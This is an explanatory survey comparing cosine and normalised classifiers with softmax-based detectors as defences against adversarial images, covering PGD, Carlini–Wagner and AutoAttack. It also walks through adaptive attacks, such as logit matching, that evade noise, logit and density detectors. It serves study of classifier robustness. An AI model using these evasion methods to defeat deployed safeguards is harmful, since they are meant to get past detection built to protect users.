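# Cosine and normalised classifiers as defences against adversarial examples, compared with softmax-based detection

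## What do softmax and cosine classifiers compute, and how are they attacked?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In the usual illustration, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but names a different animal after an attacker shifts the pixel values by tiny amounts. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the two pictures can look identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the small change that most increased the network's prediction error, and found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued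 that the main cause is how linear these networks are, which lets many tiny changes that push the output the same way add up to a big change.

Defenders aim for either correct classification or detection. In correct classification, the network should still label the altered panda as a panda. This is measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack. In detection, the network may still mislabel the input, provided that a detector (a rule that compares some score with a threshold) rejects it. Every detector also rejects some clean inputs by mistake, so a detection rate is not very informative without the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs rejected.

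Cosine classifiers mostly serve the first aim. They replace the network's usual final layer, the softmax layer, with one that compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. Softmax-based detectors serve the second aim and leave the classifier unchanged. Knowing exactly what the final layer computes helps in comparing the two approaches, because softmax and cosine classifiers differ less than their names suggest.

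### The attacker's budget and knowledge

Researchers fix in advance how much an image may change, using a perturbation budget ε. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from an image x that the classifier labels correctly. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if it is still a valid image, its distance from x is at most ε, and the classifier gives its highest score to another class.

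Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three distances in common use and note that none matches human perception perfectly. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The most common setting is L∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, whereas the usual L2 budget on the same images is 0.5, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

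Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, or build adversarial examples on a similar network and hope they transfer. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and call this realistic, since someone who can query a network can train a substitute and attack that. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box attacks transferred from other networks.

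### The softmax classifier

A classifying network has two parts. The first, by far the larger, turns the image into a list of numbers z, the embedding, which may be a few hundred numbers long. The second is the final layer. For each class k it holds a weight vector Wₖ, which has as many entries as z, and a single number bₖ, the bias. From these it computes one raw score per class, the logit:

logitₖ = Wₖ·z + bₖ

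Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(logitₖ) / Σⱼ exp(logitⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the highest logit, and its probability is the softmax confidence. During training, an optimiser adjusts all the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

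The product Wₖ·z hides two different things. By the ordinary rule for inner products,

Wₖ·z = ‖Wₖ‖ ‖z‖ cos θₖ

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and θₖ is the angle between the embedding and the class vector. Setting the bias aside, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, read off the consequence that lengths and angles both feed into the probability. The length of z is common to all classes. It stretches the gaps between the logits and leaves their order alone.

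Lengthening the embedding z widens the gaps between the logits. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) states that this always lowers the softmax loss of a correctly classified input when the weights and the direction of z are fixed. Training can therefore reduce the loss on an easy image without improving its angle. The CosFace paper says that easy images end up with much longer embeddings than hard ones as a result. *Cosine Normalization* (2017) illustrates the strength of the effect with two classes. Logits of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, while logits ten times as large give probabilities of 0 and 1 to four decimal places.

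### The cosine classifier

A cosine classifier takes the lengths out. Pereira, Joly and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperspherical embedding for novel class classification*, set it out as three constraints on the softmax classifier: every bias is zero, every class vector has length 1, and every embedding has the same fixed length s. What remains is

logitₖ = s · cos θₖ

pₖ = exp(s · cos θₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos θⱼ)

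Many papers call this normalised softmax. The code divides z and each Wₖ by their lengths, takes the inner products, and multiplies them by the scale s. Other papers divide by a temperature τ instead, which is the same operation with s = 1/τ.

The scale is there because a cosine can only lie between −1 and 1, and softmax does very little with numbers so close together. Suppose there are three classes, and an embedding has cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 with their class vectors. At s = 1 the exponentials are 2.23, 1.35 and 1.11, so the top class gets 2.23/4.68, or about 0.48. Larger scales give a very different picture:

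| Scale s | Class with cosine 0.8 | Class with cosine 0.3 | Class with cosine 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.288 | 0.236 |
| 5 | 0.899 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| 15 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The angles and the label are the same in every row, and only the confidence changes. An ordinary softmax classifier with class vectors of length 1 and no bias would give exactly the first row for an embedding of length 1 in this direction, and the last row for an embedding of length 15. Quite different angles can therefore produce a softmax confidence of 0.999, which makes the confidence hard to use as a measure of how typical an input is.

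How large should s be? Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound for CosFace. If C is the number of classes and P the probability that an embedding lying exactly on its class vector should get, then

s ≥ ((C − 1)/C) · log((C − 1)P/(1 − P))

With ten classes and a scale of s = 1, the bound caps that probability at about 0.25, even for a perfect embedding. A probability of 0.99 needs a scale of at least 6.1 with ten classes and 11.5 with a thousand. Face recognition systems use much larger scales, typically 64 according to *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper's experiments varied the scale while keeping the training recipe fixed. At 64, every network classified its training set perfectly, but the embeddings of each class were comparatively scattered. At 0.1, classification was very poor. A moderate scale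 did best on both classification and the compactness of each class.

The cosine classifier comes from face recognition. As Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa describe, engineers trained a network to classify people with the softmax loss, then discarded the final layer and compared pairs of faces by the cosine between their embeddings, which the loss had never directly optimised. To fix this mismatch, *NormFace* moved the normalisation into training, so that the loss and the comparison both used the cosine. *SphereFace* (2017), CosFace and ArcFace then added a margin.

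The margin lowers the correct class's logit during training. CosFace subtracts a constant m from the cosine for that class. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds m to the angle instead, so the correct class's logit becomes s · cos(θ + m) and the other logits are unchanged. It uses s = 64 and m = 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

In the example above, a cosine of 0.8 means an angle of 36.9 degrees. The margin increases the angle used in the loss to 65.5 degrees, which lowers the cosine to 0.41. At s = 15, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.999 to 0.84, and the loss rises from 0.0006 to 0.17. Training therefore continues to move the image's embedding towards the class vector when it would have nearly stopped under the plain cosine loss. The margin seems to matter in practice, since normalisation without it did worse than plain softmax on two of the face benchmarks in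 ArcFace's own comparison.

The margin shapes the weights during training but plays no part in how the finished network labels an image. Wang and colleagues argue that a margin makes a classifier more robust, because a small disturbance near the boundary is then less likely to change the decision. This geometric argument concerns disturbances to the embedding and doesn't establish how far an attacker can move the embedding with a small change to the pixels. The CosFace experiments used face recognition benchmarks and included no adversarial attacks.

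### How attacks search for adversarial examples

An attack keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss that training lowered. The simplest version, from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and moves each value once, by ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Each one moves the image along the sign of the gradient and then pushes it back inside the budget if it has strayed outside:

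xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the budget. The search often starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. The conjecture depends on the gradients being informative, and much of the later trouble with defences comes from cases where they are not. In these cases, known as gradient masking, the network looks robust because adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't lead the attack to them.

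Carlini and Wagner changed what the attack optimises. Their objective works on the logits and ignores the probabilities. To push an image into a target class, the attack minimises

max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

together with a penalty on the size of the change. The first term falls below zero once the target class is ahead. The constant κ sets how far ahead it has to be before the attack stops trying, so a large κ gives adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence. (This will matter for detectors that rely on low confidence.) Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives, and the best needed changes about a third the size of those from the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the one that earlier work had most often suggested. They tried their attacks on defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first.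 It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on every image.

A defence can thus look strong because it is tested with a poor attack, and Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make that less likely. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a ratio of logit differences that does not depend on the logits' scale. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein present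 it as a minimum test. An adaptive attack, whose objective is designed for the particular defence, can lower the accuracy further.

Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. For each batch of images, PGD finds changes that raise the loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write this as finding the weights that minimise the maximum loss over perturbations. When later tested with AutoAttack, one of their CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of 44%.

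Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists at 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best network has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with a clean accuracy of 99.5% for the best ordinary network. A cosine classifier has to raise these numbers to be a useful defence.

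### Three rules that give the same label

Suppose someone wants to make a trained softmax network robust by switching to cosines without changing any weights. Suppose also that there is no bias and that the class vectors all have the same length r. The classifier could pick the class with the largest inner product Wₖ·z, the one with the largest cosine, or the one whose vector is nearest to z. The last is a prototype rule, which treats each class vector as a point representing its class.

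Since Wₖ·z = r‖z‖ cos θₖ, and r‖z‖ is the same positive number for every class, the largest inner product and the largest cosine always belong to the same class. *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) puts it in terms of angles: the cosine falls steadily as the angle grows, so the largest cosine marks the class vector at the smallest angle. For distances, expand the square:

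‖z − Wₖ‖² = ‖z‖² + r² − 2 Wₖ·z

Only the last term varies between classes, so the distance is smallest for the class with the largest inner product. For any given input, all three rules therefore give the same label.

If x′ is an adversarial example for a softmax network with no bias term, its embedding z has a larger inner product with some wrong class vector than with the right one. Dividing both inner products by ‖z‖ does not change which is larger, so at fixed weights this division cannot remove any adversarial examples. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also observes that, without a bias term, the length of the embedding does not affect the predicted label. If a cosine classifier has higher robust accuracy than a softmax classifier, the improvement must come from something other than dividing by ‖z‖.

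The softmax and cosine rules can disagree when the class vectors have unequal lengths. Suppose an embedding z of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 to the vector of class A, which has length 1, and a cosine of 0.3 to the vector of class B, which has length 3. The inner products are 0.8 and 0.9, so the softmax rule picks B and the cosine rule picks A. Normalising the class vectors therefore corrects an error if A is the right answer and causes one if B is. The distance rule also picks A here, but it switches to B if z is stretched to length 50, so the length of z can matter too when the class vectors have unequal lengths. A bias can also make the length of z matter, because it has more influence when z is short. None of these effects favours the correct class in particular.

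Normalisation is more likely to improve robustness by changing training. The optimiser can no longer lower the loss by lengthening embeddings, so it has to improve their angles to the class weight vectors, and a margin requires it to improve them further. The trained network therefore has different weights and different adversarial examples, possibly fewer. Pang and colleagues add normalisation to adversarial training for this reason.

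A comparison between two separately trained networks cannot isolate the effect of the decision rule. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that classifiers based on Euclidean distance are less sensitive to disturbance than those based on inner products, and measures sensitivity as the relative change in one class's score. But the label depends on the difference between two classes' scores. For prototypes of equal length, the difference between two squared distances is exactly twice the difference between the inner products, so any disturbance that changes the label under one rule also changes it under the other. Wang's two ImageNet networks also learned different embeddings, with a mean angle to the correct class vector of 66.8 degrees under the inner-product rule and 74.3 degrees under the distance rule. Any extra robustness in the distance-based network may well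 be real, but the change of formula alone cannot explain it.

Many methods use the average embedding of a class as its prototype, which need not coincide with the class vector. Pereira and colleagues show that when one new class is added to a trained cosine classifier, the best weight vector for that class points in the same direction as the average of its normalised embeddings. The match is looser for classes the network learned in training. Deng and colleagues measured an angle of about 14 degrees between class vectors and class averages under ArcFace. Swapping one for the other moves the decision boundaries slightly, which again need not help against an attacker.

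The remaining possibility is that the attack got weaker. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the predicted probabilities. The scale and ‖z‖ can change these probabilities without changing the predicted labels. A large scale can shrink the gradient until PGD stalls. Two classifiers with exactly the same adversarial examples may therefore have different measured robust accuracies under the same attack.

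## Can softmax scores reveal an adversarial example?

The detector that needs the least extra computation would use numbers the classifier has already computed. If softmax confidence is about 0.99 on most clean images and 0.5 on attacked ones, a threshold of 0.8 separates them without retraining or a second network. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tried this with two scores. They had already found that both tend to be higher for ordinary test images than for images unlike the training data.

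The first score is the softmax confidence itself. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities are from a uniform distribution that gives each of the C classes 1/C:

KL(p ‖ u) = Σₖ pₖ log(C · pₖ)

With ten classes, the divergence is 0 when every class is equally likely and 2.30 when one class has all the probability. It depends on the probabilities of all the classes, while softmax confidence is only the highest one. Suppose one image gets 0.5 for each of two classes, and another gets 0.5 for one class with the rest spread evenly over the other nine. The confidence is 0.5 for both, but the divergences are 1.61 and 0.51. An image with a confidence of 0.99 has a divergence of at least 2.22.

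A detector built on either score rejects inputs that score too low. This works against attacks that stop as soon as the label flips, because they leave the image just past the decision boundary, where confidence is unusually low. At the boundary itself, the two classes have equal logits, so neither can have a probability above 0.5.

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) used a similar rule to back up a more elaborate detector. On CIFAR-10, the rule rejected an image if its second-highest probability was more than a quarter of its highest, which means that the top two logits differed by less than 1.39. It rejected 7% of clean images and 63% of the images made by a version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest way across the nearest decision boundary. But two other attacks, aimed at an older detector, produced images with a mean confidence of about 96%, slightly higher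 than for clean images. The rule rejected only 4% and 5.5% of those, a smaller share than it rejected of clean images.

PGD also usually produces confident misclassifications, because it keeps raising the loss long after the label has changed. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ran ordinary PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of only 2/255. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Low softmax confidence scored 0.37, meaning that the networks were usually more confident on the attacked image, even though the attack was not designed to avoid detection. Softmax confidence was much better at separating correct labels from ordinary mistakes on clean images, scoring 0.92 on the same networks.

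### What does it cost to look typical?

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to produce a normal-looking softmax output. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this on CIFAR-10. They measured the mean and standard deviation of the divergence on correctly classified images, then added a penalty to the attack that kept the attacked image's divergence within a set distance of that mean. They allowed the attack 1,000 steps to succeed.

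| Allowed distance from the mean divergence | L2 size of the change | Largest change to a pixel value | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| ½ standard deviation | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| ¼ standard deviation | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

Giving an adversarial image a typical softmax score made the L2 change 2.5 to 6.6 times as large, and the attack failed on up to 37% of images. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that an attacker can manipulate the score, but only by degrading the image. They acknowledged that attackers could already bypass the softmax detector, and suggested combining several detectors.

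The table probably overstates how hard it is for an attacker to meet these limits. Any image within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean is also within half of one, so the looser limit should be at least as easy to meet. Yet the attack succeeded less often under the looser limit, which suggests that the search missed some solutions. The experiment also didn't cap the size of the perturbation. Even the unrestricted attack changed some pixel values by about 21/255, well over the now usual limit of 8/255. The experiment therefore measured how much one fairly simple search had to change the images, which is only an upper limit on the change an attacker needs.

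### What does softmax hide?

Softmax confidence discards information in the logits that could help detect very confident attacks. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the larger and smaller logits. Once the gap passes about 17, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so gaps of 20 and 2,000 give the same result.

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, showed that images with very different logits can have the same softmax confidence. They altered a photograph of an arctic fox until ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled it a radio, and then kept altering it. Three versions had top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, and all three had a confidence of 1. Among genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit was about 52 for any class and about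 23 for the radio class. Most of the growth in the altered images' logits must come from longer embeddings, since the class vectors are fixed and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

Huge logits can also come with low confidence. If an attack raises the logits of two classes to 1,000 and 1,000.2, the top class gets a probability of only 0.55. Ozbulak and colleagues also produced images like this, with confidence staying near 0.6 while the logits kept growing. Both demonstrations kept the pixel values valid but did not limit the size of the change, so they are better evidence of what softmax can hide than of what an attacker can achieve within 8/255.

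The obvious remedy is to put the threshold on the logit. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, borrowed a rule from box plots. For each class, they collected the winning logits of correctly classified training images and found the first and third quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃. The detector rejects an image if its top logit is above

T = Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

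With k = 3, the rule rejected at most 0.07% of genuine images on any dataset tested, and with k = 5 it rejected none. It adds almost no computation, because setting the thresholds takes only one pass over the training set.

To estimate how many adversarial examples the rule catches, the researchers took the highest logit that their attacks could reach for each class and calculated what fraction of the range from zero to that logit lay above T. If T is 50 and the highest attacked logit is 200, the fraction is 75%. The averages were 26% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10, and 75% to 89% on ImageNet, depending on the network. The researchers treat these averages as approximate shares of adversarial examples detected, which would be right only if attacks spread their logits evenly over the range. With T at 50, the rule would miss an attack that stops at a logit of 30, even though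 that attack is just as harmful.

Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can evade the logit threshold by limiting the logit during the attack, and they recommend the threshold as a first filter that needs little computation. A cosine classifier would gain little from this threshold because its logits can never exceed the scale s.

### How does "The Odds are Odd" use noise?

A more ambitious test measures how the logits change when random noise is added to the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, based this five-step test on the idea that an adversarial change is finely tuned to one image. Noise should disrupt that tuning and move the logits back towards the true class, whereas the logits of a clean image should show no such shift towards another class.

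1. Classify the image x and call the predicted class y. For every other class k, record the gap dₖ(x) = logitₖ(x) − logit_y(x). All the gaps are negative, since y won.
2. Add random noise η to the pixels many times, and average the change in each gap, dₖ(x + η) − dₖ(x). A positive change means that class k gained on the predicted class.
3. Standardise the change. Subtract the mean change for that pair of classes on clean images and divide by the standard deviation. Some pairs, such as cats and dogs, move more than others under noise.
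4. Reject the image if the standardised change for any class exceeds that pair's threshold. Clean images set the thresholds, for example so that about 1% of them fail.
5. If a corrected label is useful, choose the class that exceeds its threshold by the most.

Suppose a network labels two images as cats, but the second is a dog image altered by an attack. Under noise, the dog logit minus the cat logit goes from −6.0 to −5.7 for the real cat, a change of 0.3, and from −9.0 to −5.0 for the attacked dog, a change of 4.0. If clean cat images show a mean change of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the standardised scores are about −0.2 and 6.0, so a threshold of 3 flags only the attacked dog. The network still labels the noisy dog image a cat. Roth and colleagues found that noise alone generally did not restore the right label, so they used it to detect attacks.

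Against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the test caught 99.1% of the attacked images for a wide residual network and rejected 0.2% of clean ones. A version with a trained correction step labelled 92.7% of the attacked images correctly. The attacked images were on average slightly further from the nearest boundary than natural ones (0.37 compared with 0.27), so the test wasn't simply detecting images near a boundary.

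Roth and colleagues also attacked their own defence. At each step, their attack averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the model would still give the wrong label when noise was added. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images rejected. They took this as evidence that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

### How does logit matching defeat the test?

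Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 published defences and got past all of them. For this one, they split the detection score into two parts. Leaving out the standardisation, the score for class k is

[logit_y(x) − logitₖ(x)] − average of [logit_y(x + η) − logitₖ(x + η)]

The first bracket is the predicted class's lead on the image as submitted, and the second is its lead after noise is added. The score is the amount of lead lost to noise, and an attack can produce a high score in two ways. PGD produces a very large lead, so noise can reduce it by a large amount. An attack that seeks the smallest change to the image produces a very small lead, which noise easily turns negative.

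Roth and colleagues averaged PGD over noise. This attack preserves the lead under noise, but it uses the wrong objective and still pushes the lead on the submitted image far above normal.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the objective. They picked a clean image from another class, recorded its logits, and used PGD to bring the attacked image's logits as close to them as possible:

minimise ‖logits(x′) − logits(clean image of another class)‖²

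The attacked image then has the wrong label with ordinary confidence. This attack always fooled the classifier within the 8/255 perturbation limit, and the test detected only 17% of the attacked images. A stronger version of the test, which used ten kinds of noise, detected 10%. Checking more kinds of noise gives clean images more chances to fail, so the thresholds have to be looser. These attacks ignored the noise but still did far better than the one that averaged over 100 noisy copies. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching objective over noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false-positive rate.

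Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently reached the same result in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). Their attack made an image's logits match the target class's average logits, both with and without noise. At a perturbation size of 8/255, and with 5% of clean images rejected, the test caught at most 2.2% of attacked images at any noise level.

Hosseini and colleagues then tested whether a better detector could use the same information. A small neural network trained on the clean and noisy logits caught at least 99% of the attacked images from a standard attack, but at most 1.6% from the matching attack. Retraining it on matched examples raised detection to 62.7%, but a new attack that also targeted the retrained detector cut this to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of alternating attacks and retraining, the detector caught 83.1% of the original matched examples but only 2.9% of new ones made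 against it. They concluded that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. This is stronger than the evidence alone supports, because they tested only one network and one dataset, but the repeated retraining means a badly chosen threshold is unlikely to explain the detector's failures.

Softmax confidence, the divergence from uniform and the box-plot threshold all use only the logits. If an attacked image has exactly the same logits as a clean image, any detector of this kind must give both the same score, so it can't reject one and accept the other. In practice the logits match only approximately, but detectors also need some tolerance because clean images vary. A noise test is harder to fool because the logits of the noisy copies must match too, but the experiments show that attackers can achieve this on ordinary networks.

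Standard attacks look easy to detect because of how researchers set them up. Some minimise the change to the input and stop almost on the decision boundary, while others use the whole perturbation budget and end up with extreme confidence. An adversarial example needs neither trait, and the κ setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack already let an attacker choose a confidence level in between. By 2017 the same two researchers had bypassed ten other detectors. A defender could instead train the classifier to be unconfident on attacked inputs, but that changes the network rather than just reading its existing scores.

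### Where do softmax and logit scores stand now?

In the clearest recent test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, used PGD at 8/255 to make a classifier choose a target class while also optimising against each detector's own score. They included the energy score, −log Σₖ exp(logitₖ), which combines all the logits and is lower when they are large. They set the thresholds to reject about 5% of clean images and compared the scores with a verifier, a second network trained on attacked images.

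| Dataset | Attacks caught by softmax confidence | Attacks caught by energy | Attacks caught by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50% | 0.60% | 38.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.27% | 2.37% | 41.7% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 0.03% | 0.07% | 46.9% |

A detector that rejected 5% of all images at random would catch 5% of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on softmax confidence caught a tenth as many, because the attack made its images look more normal by that measure than most clean ones.

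The verifier's score is also a softmax probability. The verifier rejects an image when it gives a low probability to the class that the main classifier chose. Its performance depends on training on attacks. Without that training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01. Even with it, more than half of the attacks got through, and the verifier caught only 2.7% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the perturbation had a large L2 limit of 3.0.

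Most newer detectors disturb the image and check how the softmax output responds, as Roth and colleagues did with logits. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes sliding a mask across the image and rejecting the image if the predictions become too uncertain. Kalita and Singh apply six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression, and check whether the label and confidence remain stable. Against the PGD attack at 2/255, this consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax confidence. An attacker who also optimises for stability can evade the check, although the attack then succeeds much less often.

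*TriScore* (2026) combines the energy score with two such probes to detect unfamiliar inputs. It reports the share of attacked inputs that the network misclassifies and the detector misses, at a 5% false-positive rate. Across four networks, this share was 16% to 77% for an attack that ignored the detector. It rose to between 86% and 99% when the attack also optimised for evading the detector, with the most effective weight on that goal. At least 99% of the same images also evaded detection by softmax confidence, the largest logit and the energy score, although the attack was not optimised against those scores.

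When the attack put too much weight on evading the detector, its success fell to between 15% and 24%, because it often failed to change the label. Someone who tried only that weight could easily have concluded that the detector was robust.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests a score that measures how much the softmax output changes under learned image transformations, relative to the change in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for five standard attacks. The researchers also combined it with a second score, based on inconsistencies between layers, and attacked the whole system with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With 5% of clean images rejected, the system withstood the attack on only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

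The same detector did much better when Yun and colleagues put it on an adversarially trained classifier, where the system withstood the attack on more than 93% of such images. Tramèr and colleagues had left this combination as an open question. Logit matching probably stops working on an adversarially trained network because it is hard to give an image the logits of another class within the budget. But the 93% counts rejected attacks as successes for the defence and leaves out images that the classifier got wrong without an attack, so it is not comparable with the 75% robust accuracy of the best classifier on RobustBench. It also comes from a limited set of attacks, and Yun and colleagues list stronger detector-aware optimisation and repeated restarts as future work.

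## Can distance or density in embedding space reveal an adversarial example?

Logits are fairly easy for an attacker to match because there are few of them. A CIFAR-10 network may use a linear final layer to compute ten logits from an embedding with 512 entries, so the embedding can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. An attacked image might therefore have ordinary logits but an embedding unlike any from the training images, and a detector that measures distance or density in embedding space could catch it.

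Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, gave the usual reason for expecting distance or density to reveal an adversarial example. They assume that real images fill only a thin, curved region of the space of all possible images (the data manifold), and that each class has its own part of it. An attack changes the classifier's label without changing what the picture shows, so it should push the image off its own class's part of the manifold without landing it on another's.

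Low density then makes the image easy to detect if it lands far from the training images of the class the network now assigns it to. But it may land close to those images, either near the decision boundary or in a pocket well away from it, and Feinman and colleagues acknowledge that density may not work there.

### Kernel density

Their density score compares an image's embedding z with the embeddings zᵢ of all N training images that carry the predicted label:

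density(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / σ²)

The detector rejects an image whose density falls below a threshold. The bandwidth σ sets how close a training image has to be to count towards that density. A training image at a distance of σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, one at 2σ contributes 0.018, and one at 3σ contributes 0.0001. If σ is too small, the estimate has gaps between training points, and clean images that fall in those gaps get rejected. If σ is too large, all images get about the same density.

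Feinman and colleagues combined density with a second score that measures how much the softmax output varies over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. Across five attacks, the combination had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN. When they tracked a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack, the density under the true class fell at each step while the density under the wrong class rose. They took this to support the premise, but it also suggests that an attacker who keeps going can reach a normal density.

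### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats all directions in embedding space alike, although clean embeddings vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, corrected for this with the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the mean embedding μₖ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how embeddings spread around their class means. The score is

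M(x) = −minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Suppose the embeddings have two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and one class has its mean at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from that mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, so the first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four. If the other classes are far away, only the second point looks suspicious.

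The score is closely related to softmax. If each class really does have a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the log-density of z under class k is, up to a constant,

μₖᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ − ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z

The first two terms are a weight vector times the embedding plus a bias, which is just a logit. The third is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. The Mahalanobis score keeps that third term, which is where information about how unusual z is overall can survive. (The argument does not run backwards: a network with a softmax layer need not have Gaussian embeddings. Lee and colleagues supported the assumption by showing that the nearest class mean, measured this way, predicted labels about as accurately as softmax did.)

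The full detector computes a score at several layers. It also nudges the input slightly to raise each score, which helps separate clean images from abnormal ones, and then takes a weighted sum. A logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images sets the weights. On CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet, Lee and colleagues measured these AUROCs:

| Score | DeepFool, trained on DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner, trained on Carlini–Wagner | Iterative gradient attack, trained on one-step attack | Carlini–Wagner, trained on one-step attack |
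|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with softmax confidence | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The 0.16 means that a detector trained on the one-step attack usually rated iteratively attacked images as less likely to be adversarial than clean images. That detector also used softmax confidence, which iterative attacks tend to raise. Mahalanobis distance transferred between attacks much better, but none of these attacks were designed to avoid detection.

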